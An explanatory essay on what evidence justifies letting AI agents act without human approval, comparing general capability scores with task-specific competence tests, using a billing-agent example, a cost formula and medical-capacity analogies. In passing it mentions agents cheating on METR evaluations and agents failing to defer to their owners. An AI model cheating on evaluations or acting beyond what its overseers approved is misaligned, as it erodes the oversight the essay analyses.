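# Task-specific competence tests and general capability scores as grounds for letting AI agents act unsupervised

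## What it means to let an AI agent act unsupervised

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running commands on a computer or sending orders to a supplier. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to act on, an agent sends emails, moves money or changes records itself. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide which of its actions a person must approve first, and what evidence would justify dropping that requirement. That evidence could be the underlying model's performance across many different tests, or proof that the agent is competent at the particular kind of decision in question.

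Researchers and companies do not agree on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition and contrasts two from leading developers. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. OpenAI's wording makes independence part of the definition. A definition based on goals, tools and repeated action, close to the one in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), does not specify how independent an agent should be.

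An AI agent's action is unsupervised if it takes effect before any person has approved it. Suppose a subscription company uses an agent to answer routine billing queries, issue refunds and close accounts. A refund is supervised if a clerk must approve it before the money is sent, but unsupervised if the clerk only reviews it afterwards, however carefully. Because the term applies to single actions, the company can let the agent answer queries and pay small refunds unsupervised while requiring staff to approve every account closure.

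The company has reason to treat the three actions differently. A wrong answer can be corrected with a second email and a wrong refund costs some money, but closing the wrong account may destroy records that nobody can restore. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026), a paper on how software teams should write requirements for agents, recommends that the team record why it needs an agent before designing one. It counts irreversible actions, high-stakes actions and outcomes that nobody can verify against using an agent, regardless of how many points are in its favor. By that standard, the company might not let the agent close accounts at all.

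### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without the user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another agent. The paper describes five levels, named after the user's role, and illustrates them all with one example. At every level, the agent has the same model, tools and computer, and the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

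At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work, finds the reports and opens the datasets, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly and keeps part of the work, perhaps the data analysis, and the two work in parallel. The user can take over the agent's part at any time, for example if it starts looping on a search or inventing references. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who comments on the plan, advises on which literature to pursue, and can pause the agent and ask for changes. The agent leads the planning and does the work, and it might not let the user take over.

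In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the user at level 4 is an approver. The agent shows its plan for information only, and contacts the user when it meets an obstacle it cannot clear, such as a login screen, or an action that needs the user's consent. At level 5 the user is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off-switch. The paper says the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but allows for exceptions where the agent works in a sealed environment or where the material is so complex that the user's interventions would make the result worse.

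Unsupervised action starts well below level 5. A level 1 agent carries out its own suggestions only after the user approves them, but from level 2 upwards the agent does some work while the user is busy elsewhere. At higher levels, fewer actions wait for a person's approval, so more depends on the agent recognising which ones should. Feng and colleagues leave open how a level 4 agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. The subscription company could avoid the problem with a blunt rule that every closure needs approval. If it told the agent to ask only about "serious" closures, it would be relying on the agent to judge which ones are serious.

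An agent escalates a case when it hands it to a person instead of deciding it. In 2025 Mirsky proposed a different scale, with six levels from 0 to 5, on which an agent must be able to escalate to reach level 3. A level 2 agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks alone, and a level 3 agent can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and transfer control to a human. *Agents of Chaos* places the agents in its study at Mirsky's level 2. They sent email, ran shell commands and managed files, but could not reliably recognise when they should defer to their owners. Levels on the two scales are not equivalent, because Mirsky's level 3 describes an ability of the agent, whereas level 3 in the scheme of Feng and colleagues describes an arrangement between an agent and its user. A developer could set up that arrangement for an agent with poor judgment of its own limits.

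### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. In their example, they keep the model and tools fixed and describe five different working arrangements, so the agent's ability alone cannot determine which one it works under. A developer can require an agent with excellent benchmark results to consult its user before every action, and can let a much weaker agent run alone on simple, well-scoped tasks.

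They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which an agent's tools can widen or restrict. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. In the office example, whether the agent can access the account-closing function is a separate choice from whether it must ask before using it. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review of medical agents, similarly argues that developers should specify autonomy for a particular task, setting and permission structure, and should not treat it as an intrinsic attribute of a model. Most of the systems in that review had been evaluated only as assistive or supervised tools.

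This seems right as a point about concepts, and it has a practical use, since a company that buys a better model need not give it more freedom. But the claim leaves open what would justify giving more freedom, and capability is relevant to that question. Feng and colleagues propose to measure autonomy with an "assisted evaluation", in which the evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent reaches a chosen success threshold, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, a standby user adds approvals in the next round, then consultation, and so on until the agent passes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* thus assigns a level by the least help with which the agent succeeds, which depends largely on what the agent can do on those tasks. The certificates the paper proposes, which would cap an agent's level, also depend on a stated model, set of tools and environment.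 Developers are free to choose a level, but judging whether they have chosen well still requires evidence about performance.

### Two grounds for permission

A general capability score is a single number for a model's ability, computed from its results on many different tests. A company that relies on this score would build its office agent on one of the top-scoring models and let the agent handle queries, refunds and closures. It would do so because it expects a model that can do difficult work in many fields to be able to handle a refund.

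A task-specific competence test examines an agent on one kind of decision, against a standard for that kind. Decisions are of the same kind if their inputs, skills and stakes are similar enough that success on some is evidence about the rest. Refund claims for late parcels probably form one kind. Closing an account on suspicion of fraud is another, even if it is done on the same screen, because it relies on different evidence and a mistake does different damage. To test an agent on refunds, a company might set a pass mark, then compare the agent's decisions on several hundred old claims with those of experienced staff. A pass would justify letting the agent decide refund claims unsupervised, but not other kinds of decision.

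The general capability score also measures a model, which many companies may use in many products, while the task-specific test measures the agent as this company has set it up, with its instructions, tools and refund policy. An error in the policy document could make the agent fail the test but would not change the model's score.

### Competence for a particular decision

The idea that competence depends on the decision being made, and isn't a general trait of the person making it, is much older than AI agents. In medicine, a patient's ability to make their own medical decisions is called decision-making capacity, or often "competence". *Decision-Making Capacity* (Hawkins and Charland 2008, revised 2020), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports almost universal agreement that assessors should judge capacity for a specific decision, at a particular time and in a particular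 context. Some decisions demand more understanding than others, and patients should be able to use the abilities they have as fully as they can. *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice*, a guide for family doctors, gives the example of a patient who may be able to consent to a new medication but not to high-risk abdominal surgery. The law in England and Wales follows the same principle. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity "in relation to a matter", and the Act's official notes explain that the definition does not concern any theoretical ability to make decisions generally.

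Medicine once used something like a general score to judge capacity: the mini-mental state examination, which asks patients where they are, for instance, or has them count back from 100 in sevens. Hawkins and Charland report that the field now considers it too global for that purpose, though clinicians still use it as a rough check on orientation. The belief that capacity is global persists. *Major Neurocognitive Disorders and the 50 Shades of Capacity* cites a survey of nearly 400 psychiatrists and geriatricians in which this was the most common misconception. Practitioners in *Assessing Older Adults' Decision-Making Capacity for Independent Living* described trying to get colleagues to stop relying on cognitive screening scores. General ability still matters, however. The most influential model of capacity uses the same four abilities for every decision: communicating a choice, understanding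 the facts, appreciating that they apply to oneself, and reasoning with them. For patients so severely impaired that they can make almost none of their own medical decisions, a general finding is enough to settle particular cases.

Bioethicists have argued since 1984 over whether a patient needs more competence to make a riskier choice. An English court held in Re T that "the more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required". *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) reviewed 41 publications and found that 22 favoured a threshold that rises with risk. Another 12 favoured keeping the threshold fixed but requiring more evidence that the patient meets it when the risk is higher, and 7 endorsed neither view.

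Supporters of the rising threshold weigh two possible errors, overruling a competent patient and letting an incompetent one come to harm. The second error gets worse as the harm grows, so they think the bar should rise too. Critics reply that the same patient could then be competent to accept a treatment but incompetent to refuse it, which many of them find incoherent, and that doctors could use "risk" as a pretext for overriding choices they dislike. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a cookery student makes a perfect omelette nine times in ten. Her skill is the same whether her breakfast or her place at chef school depends on the result, but failure matters more when her place is at stake. The two camps disagree about whether that difference belongs in the meaning of "competent". Berens and Kim's tally suggests that the dispute is partly about definitions. Of the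 17 publications that let outside factors such as risk into the definition of competence, 16 backed the rising threshold, compared with none of the 9 that defined it by the person's abilities alone.

The choice matters less for the subscription company than for a hospital. More is at stake in closures than in refunds, so the agent has more to prove before the company trusts it with them. The company can set a higher pass mark for closures, or keep one pass mark and run a longer trial first.

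The analogy with patients fails because the reason for assessing their competence doesn't carry over to AI agents. A competent patient has a claim to decide about his or her own life. Roberts (2017), in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, argues that people who have shown competence have a right not to be permanently blocked, temporarily delayed, or subjected to further competence checks, since endless checking would also stop them from living by their own plans. Roberts would measure risk by the patient's own values, so a magician who still dreams of performing would face a higher standard for having a hand amputated than a woman who has long wanted to lose a leg would face for having it removed. The UK's General Medical Council, in *Circumstances that affect the decision-making process*, tells doctors to start from the presumption that every adult patient has capacity.

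An office agent's permission concerns other people's money and accounts, and the risk that matters is the customer's. The company can retest the agent every week or withdraw its permission overnight without disrupting anyone's life plans. Medicine requires a yes-or-no verdict because somebody must have final authority over the patient's treatment, but the company can choose an arrangement in between, such as letting the agent prepare closures for a clerk to approve. Withholding permission from a competent agent takes up staff time and keeps customers waiting, but it does not deprive the agent of authority over its own life.

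This difference also weakens much of the case against risk-sensitive standards when they apply to agents, because most of the objections Berens and Kim catalogued are about paternalism. One objection that still applies is that it is unclear where the higher threshold should lie, though only two of the 41 publications they reviewed raised it.

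## The case for relying on a general capability score

Few authors argue that a general capability score alone justifies letting an agent act unsupervised. The strongest case for this view combines findings from researchers who hold that ability in AI models is largely general, though they may not endorse the whole argument.

Employers already rely on general ability when they hire people. A firm doesn't test a capable graduate on every task she will meet, because it expects someone who does many difficult things well to cope with new ones. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research in which general intelligence strongly predicts people's job performance across occupations. If AI models have a similar general ability, a company could rely on a model's general score when letting it make kinds of decisions on which nobody has tested it.

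### Placing models and benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. No single benchmark can compare all models, because new models get nearly full marks on old tests and old models would get nothing on new ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic used a version of the method in safety evaluations of its model Claude Mythos Preview, according to online notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

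Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method. They assume that each model has a single capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is steep when all the questions are about equally hard.

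The scale needs a fixed point, so Ho and colleagues give WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and its later model GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 85% and 93%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, GPT-4o would score 5%, because 4 × (1.77 − 2.5) is −2.92, and GPT-5 would score 65%, because 4 × (2.65 − 2.5) is 0.6. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 8 points on the easy test and about 60 on the hard one.

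To estimate the capabilities and difficulties, a program starts with all of them at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts these values until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. That was enough because the results overlap. If the models tested on two benchmarks scored well on one and badly on the other, the program can estimate which is harder, and can then compare a model tested only on the first with a model tested only on the second.

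The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In autumn 2026, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software benchmarks alone, Fable led Astra by 167 to 164.

### How much one number explains

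Models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on others. Otherwise, a single score would be of little use. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A correlation of 1 means that two tests rank the models in the same order, and one around 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks from the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as a maths test and a coding test. That small drop is what we would expect if models had a general ability.

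Principal component analysis can detect the same pattern without assuming that it exists. It starts from a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models. This sum is called the first principal component. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If the benchmarks measured unrelated skills, no single sum would capture much of the variation.

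Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this analysis to benchmarks created since 2023. The first component accounted for about half of the total variation in scores. Every benchmark had a positive weight in it and the weights were fairly even, so it is close to a plain average. The share is similar for human intelligence tests, where Krakauer gives a typical range of 40–60%.

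These figures probably overstate how useful a general score is to a company choosing a model today. If a school tested children aged five to fifteen on spelling and throwing a ball, the results would correlate strongly because older children are better at both, but the correlation might be weak among the ten-year-olds alone. Models released years apart are like the mixed-age group, since newer ones are better at almost everything. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own correlations, and notes that the results on one of its benchmarks run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. The subscription company would be choosing between models released within a few months of each other.

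Krakauer found that among 19 models with results on the same five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. To try to remove the effect of time, Krakauer then subtracted from each score the part predicted by the model's release date. The component still accounted for 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, so the general factor doesn't only reflect newer models being better. The general factor may be weakening, though. On a set of four benchmarks, its share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The later group contains only four models, too few to establish a decline.

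### One ability or many

Epoch AI offers two explanations of why scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that developers have to improve separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers pay to improve all of these abilities. Benchmark results look roughly the same in both worlds.

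This difference matters a lot when deciding whether to let the agent act unsupervised. No public benchmark covers refund claims under the subscription company's own policy. In a deep world, that gap hardly matters, because whatever raised the model's maths and coding scores would also improve its refund decisions. In a contingent world, the high scores show that the developer invested in maths and coding, and they are evidence about refunds only if it also invested in something similar. It may well have done so, since refunds are a common commercial task, but it is less likely to have trained the model to decide whether a particular customer has committed fraud.

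Epoch AI found some evidence of separate abilities in a smaller component, of borderline statistical significance, which it named "Claudiness". The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. They were better than their general ability would suggest at operating computers and doing office tasks, and worse at vision and advanced maths. Anthropic's focus on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at maths, which Epoch AI counts as slight evidence for the contingent world. It gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries, although they might do that even if skills transferred well between industries.

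Krakauer also sees specialisation beyond the general factor. After removing that factor from the five benchmarks, Krakauer found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the factor is nearly an average of the five scores. Subtracting it leaves remainders that roughly cancel out, and five such remainders would have an average correlation near −0.25 whatever the models were like. The positive correlations that remained between competition maths and graduate-level science, and between school arithmetic and writing code, are more informative.

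A better test would check whether the general score predicted results on an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for. But, as Epoch AI acknowledges, outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which benchmarks would be unusual. Even if the general score's predictive power depends on what developers choose to train for, the score would be informative about the popular tasks on which they compete. It would become less reliable as decisions became more unusual, and companies are least likely to have their own tests for those decisions.

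### Task length as a measure of ability

A company cannot tell from an index value of 166 whether a model is good enough for a given job. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a proper unit, so a higher score may show that a model is better but not by how much. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that even the two models leading the index fell short of what Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

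Human working time is a more intuitive unit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the non-profit evaluator METR updates as it tests new models, defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed with a given probability. Length here means the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent spends. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

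GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A company would want much better odds before letting an agent issue refunds. METR also reports 80% horizons, but not 99% horizons. Measuring those would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and any faulty tasks could greatly change the result.

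Time horizons have grown so quickly that METR has struggled to find tasks hard enough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In June, METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's horizon after running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update that added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

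The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's update also included open-ended work that a program cannot mark. Models did worse on this work, and METR's staff judged that none of the new AI evaluations the models designed were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

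The time horizon supports the case for general ability mainly because a general score predicts it. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. The median was 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison. The general score therefore predicted agents' performance on METR's tasks better than a typical single benchmark did. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used similar scores to forecast a horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos before METR had tested it. METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours at the time, so they could not test the forecast precisely.

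Predicting one set of software tasks from other technical tests is also easier than predicting ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that the 80%-success horizons inferred from the index are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

### Autonomy as a limit on complexity

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., March 2026) proposes a measure that links ability directly to autonomy. It defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex task the agent can complete without help at or above a chosen success rate. Feng and colleagues instead treat autonomy as something the developer decides.

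Complexity here means the number of distinct steps in a task, after merging low-level actions such as clicks into steps with a purpose. Wang and colleagues prefer steps to human time, because the time depends on the skill of the people doing the task as well as on its difficulty. If SR(k) is the agent's success rate on tasks with k steps and H is the required rate, then

autonomy = the largest k for which SR(k) ≥ H.

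Suppose the company requires an 80% success rate, and its agent succeeds on 95% of one-step tasks, 88% of two-step tasks, 81% of three-step tasks and 70% of four-step tasks. The agent's autonomy level is three. The company could let it do tasks of up to three steps alone and split longer ones into parts, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

This rule is more usable than a minimum index score because it includes a standard of reliability. But Wang and colleagues found no single limit that held for all work. They plot separate curves for different domains and skills and advise users to consult the curve for their task, which brings the proposal somewhat closer to task-specific testing.

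Neither the number of steps in a task nor the hours it takes a person measures how much harm a mistake would do. Closing an account might take the agent one step and a clerk one minute, so it would rank among the agent's easiest tasks on either scale, even though the subscription company has the most reason to supervise it.

### Practical arguments

A company that doubts whether ability is deeply general might still use a general score, because part of an agent's value is that it can do things nobody listed in advance. If a customer asks the office agent to merge two accounts and explain a tax line on an invoice, a test of refund decisions won't show whether it can. Wang and colleagues count 5,806 tasks involving computer use in 743 US occupations, and no company could anticipate every variation on them. A general score gives at least some evidence of how the agent will handle an unexpected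 request.

The benchmarks behind general capability scores also have gaps. Wang and colleagues found that only 1.4% of the agent benchmark examples they mapped concerned management and 0.3% legal work, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their collection leans towards maths and reasoning. An agent can also escalate an unlisted request or draft a response for a clerk to approve. Unlisted tasks are therefore a good reason to buy a capable general model and let it attempt many things, but a weaker reason to let all its attempts take effect without approval.

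A general score can also take less time and work to produce than new tests. An evaluation on METR's tasks involves about 1,000 runs and takes at least one to two weeks, because staff have to repair faulty tasks and check whether the agent cheated. In May 2026 METR still had no horizons for several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Ho and colleagues' program takes a few seconds because it reuses existing results, and Epoch AI needs only four benchmark scores to add a model to the index. Testing each kind of decision properly can take a great many examples, and the company may have to repeat the work whenever it changes models.

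The company could use the formula to save some of that work by treating its refund test as one more benchmark. Suppose GPT-4o agrees with experienced staff on 70% of old claims, and Claude Opus 4, which has a capability of 2.26, agrees on 85%. Those results imply a difficulty of about 1.3 and a slope of about 1.8, which give a prediction of 92% for GPT-5 before anyone has tested it. The prediction would help the company decide which models to try, but it would be a poor basis for letting one act unsupervised. Two results will fit a curve of this kind whether or not the curve is right, and a model from another developer may have different strengths. The subscription company also has only three kinds of action to test, so the work of testing is a stronger reason to rely on a general score for a business with hundreds.

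Developers can also train a model to pass a test, and this is easier when the test is narrow. If a regulator published an exam on refund decisions, a developer could collect thousands of similar claims and train its model on them without improving its other abilities. To raise a score based on 41 benchmarks in the same way, the developer would have to train for many of them. Epoch AI accepts that developers optimise for particular benchmarks and that the index may overrate some models as a result.

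An index's breadth offers less protection against training for the test if developers make progress by training for everything at once. A narrow test is also easy to train for only if the developer can see it. Many of the benchmarks in the index are public, but the subscription company can keep its old refund claims and its staff's decisions on them private.

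## The case for testing each kind of decision

Supporters of task-specific tests note that agents do some tasks better than others. Andon Labs, a startup that tests whether AI agents can run real businesses, put one agent in charge of a café in Stockholm and another in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Duet's *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* reports that both agents kept day-to-day operations going. But the café's agent ordered large quantities of supplies that did not match the menu it had designed, and the shop's agent struggled to set prices that fitted demand. These are two anecdotes, and Duet blames loose goals and weak oversight as well as the agents. Still, an owner who knew only that the underlying models scored well in general would have had no warning that ordering or pricing needed a check.

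*Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) describes uneven competence in medicine. A supervisor may trust a student to take a patient's history in one setting but watch the same student closely in another. Similarly, a model may answer exam questions correctly but fail when it has to follow a hospital's local protocols or work from an incomplete record.

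A general score could be enough for a model with uneven abilities if even its worst kind of decision were good enough, because nobody would need to know which kind that was. But how good is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and that varies enormously between decisions.

Supporters also argue that an agent should have no more authority than the evidence supports. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) states that "autonomy must not be granted in advance" and ties each level of permission to a level of evidence. Even at its third level, a clinical system acts only in clearly defined cases and under continued supervision. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives a reason to gather the evidence early. People limit the harm from an agent's mistakes while they supervise it and can reverse its actions, but once they step back, safety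 depends on what the organisation checked and designed beforehand.

### A cost rule for unsupervised action

A simple calculation shows how the cost of a mistake affects the standard an agent should meet. Suppose an agent makes one kind of decision with error rate e, and each uncaught error costs the company L. Reviewing a decision costs r, and the reviewer catches a share d of the errors.

If the agent acts unsupervised, the expected cost of each decision is eL. If a person reviews the decision first, the company pays r and still loses L whenever the reviewer misses an error, so the expected cost is r + (1 − d)eL. Unsupervised action is therefore cheaper when

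eL < r + (1 − d)eL.

Subtracting (1 − d)eL from both sides leaves deL < r, which gives

e < r / (dL).

The quantity deL is the average loss that a review prevents. Reviewing is worth the money only if it prevents more than it costs.

Suppose a review costs $2 and catches half of all errors. If an uncaught wrong refund costs the subscription company $40, the limit on the agent's error rate for refunds is 2 / (0.5 × 40), or 10%. If an uncaught wrong account closure costs $40,000, the limit for closures is 0.01%, or one error in 10,000 decisions. Suppose also that the agent gets 3% of refunds and 0.5% of closures wrong.

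| | Refund | Account closure |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from an uncaught error | $40 | $40,000 |
| Highest acceptable error rate | 10% | 0.01% |
| Agent's error rate | 3% | 0.5% |
| Expected cost if unsupervised | $1.20 | $200 |
| Expected cost with review | $2.60 | $102 |

The agent qualifies to issue refunds unsupervised but not to close accounts, even though it is six times as accurate at closures. A general capability score supplies none of the four numbers in the rule. It might help the company guess e, but the other three depend on the company's customers and staff.

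*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads entries from financial documents. The rule applies to each entry separately, and the paper concludes that no single confidence threshold is generally best for all of them, because the consequences of errors, the cost of review and the skill of reviewers vary. The subscription company could likewise let its agent pay the refund claims it is most likely to have judged correctly and escalate the rest. That works only if the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right about whole claims, which the company would have to test.

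### What the rule leaves out

Reviewers sometimes block actions that were correct. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, which sets out a method for choosing between a person and a machine to detect failures, counts false alarms as well as misses for both. To add them here, let f be the share of correct actions that the reviewer wrongly rejects and G the cost of each rejection. The limit becomes

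e < (r + fG) / (dL + fG).

If clerks wrongly reject 2% of good refunds and each rejection costs $50 in complaints and lost business, the limit for refunds rises from 10% to about 14%. With the same figures, the limit for closures rises only to 0.015%.

The rule also assumes that a reviewer can remove errors but never add them. In the version for financial documents, a fixed share of entries is wrong after review, however good the software was. If that share were 1% for closures, the limit would be 1% plus r/L, or just over 1%, and the agent, with a 0.5% error rate, would qualify to close accounts alone. The original rule, under which it would not qualify, probably fits a clerk who checks the agent's decision for mistakes. The version for financial documents fits a clerk who decides the case afresh and overrides the agent, which could make a good agent's results worse. The company would have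 to test its clerks as well as its agent to know which version to use.

If clerks catch only a tenth of errors, the error limit for refunds rises to 50%, and an agent that gets four refunds in ten wrong would qualify to act alone. It would be more sensible to improve the reviews or stop using the agent, but the rule leaves out the option of stopping because it compares only supervised and unsupervised use. For closures, stopping could be cheaper. Even the supervised agent costs the company an expected $102 per closure, while a clerk who spent $10 worth of time on each one and got one in a thousand wrong would cost an expected $50. The rule's results therefore depend heavily on how many errors human reviewers catch, and there are some measurements of this from coding agents.

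A review may also cost more than the reviewer's wages, because other work waits while it happens. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this delay and finds that when reviewing time is scarcer, a check is worthwhile only at a higher level of risk. If a backlog doubled the real cost of a review to $4, the limit for refunds would double to 20%. An agent could then qualify during a busy week without having improved. Letting it act unsupervised that week may be reasonable, but the company shouldn't treat its qualifying as evidence of competence.

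Some mistakes lead to others. An agent that records the wrong customer on Monday may send that customer's refunds to the wrong person on Tuesday. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the harm from each unreviewed action grow with the share of actions that go unreviewed. Without that effect, the cheapest policy is to review every action if the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. This matches the rule above with a perfect reviewer. In the paper's example with the effect included, an agent whose expected harm is about a third of the review cost should take 78% of its actions unreviewed. When the expected harm is 80% of the review cost, that share falls to 8%, although the simple rule would still leave every action unreviewed.

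Expected cost also leaves out how losses are spread over time. A thousand wrong refunds cost $40,000 whether they happen over five years or in one afternoon, but a small company might survive only the slower loss. An agent that misreads a policy can cause the sudden kind, because it can repeat the same mistake on every claim until somebody notices.

Finally, some losses have no sensible price. The company can estimate the cost of a wrong refund from its accounts, but a hospital that puts a dollar value on a patient's death has made a moral judgment that can't be checked with the formula. Raising L without limit pushes the acceptable error rate towards zero, which amounts to requiring a review every time. It would be more honest to state that requirement openly for such decisions.

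### Permission by activity in medical training

Medical educators have worked on this kind of permission since 2005, when they introduced entrustable professional activities (EPAs). An EPA is a piece of professional work, such as caring for a healthy newborn or handing a patient over to another team. As trainees show they can do an activity, they get less supervision for it. *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace* distinguishes a supervisor's decision to let a trainee do something on a particular day from a formal decision, typically made by a team using several pieces of evidence. It compares the formal decision to a licence for one activity.

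*Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities* (Schumacher, West and colleagues, 2020) covers 1,987 trainee paediatricians in 23 US programmes. Committees in each programme rated them on a selection of 17 activities, up to twice a year. For ten of the activities, the scale had eight levels. At the lowest level, a trainee could only watch. The middle levels progressed from having a supervisor in the room, to having one double-check all the findings, to having one double-check only the key findings. At level 7 the trainee could work unsupervised, and at level 8 the trainee could supervise others.

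By graduation, at least 90% of trainees had reached the unsupervised level on only 8 of the 17 activities. Fewer than 60% had reached it for common behavioural and mental health problems. These trainees had all qualified as doctors and completed the same kind of three-year programme, yet their readiness varied widely by activity. This is good evidence that a general qualification can conceal gaps in people's competence, though the ratings were committees' judgments and did not measure patient outcomes.

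It is less clear that activity-by-activity permission produces better doctors. *Entrustable professional activities in medical education* (Fernandes, Neves and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 478 studies. Only 57 had the impact of introducing EPAs as a main focus, and only 10 were randomised trials. About 13% reported any effort to validate their assessment tools, and 4% looked at cost-effectiveness. The studies averaged 53% of the possible marks for quality, although newer ones tended to score higher. Nearly half mentioned improvements in learning or assessment, but with so few controlled comparisons it is hard to know how much EPAs contributed.

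Collecting enough evidence for each activity has also proved difficult. *Implementation of Core Entrustable Professional Activities in the Internal Medicine Clerkship* gathered 10,034 ratings of 398 medical students, an average of 25 each. Students averaged nearly five ratings each for giving oral presentations but only 0.27 for contributing to a culture of safety, so most had none for that activity. *Comparing Entrustment Decision-Making Outcomes of the Core Entrustable Professional Activities Pilot, 2019-2020* covered 732 graduating students. The share of decisions in which a student was judged ready for indirect supervision rose from 43% to 60% in a year, as more workplace assessments became available. Few students were judged ready for urgent care, obtaining informed consent and three other activities, which also had few assessments. A student without permission may lack the skill, or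 supervisors may never have seen the student use it.

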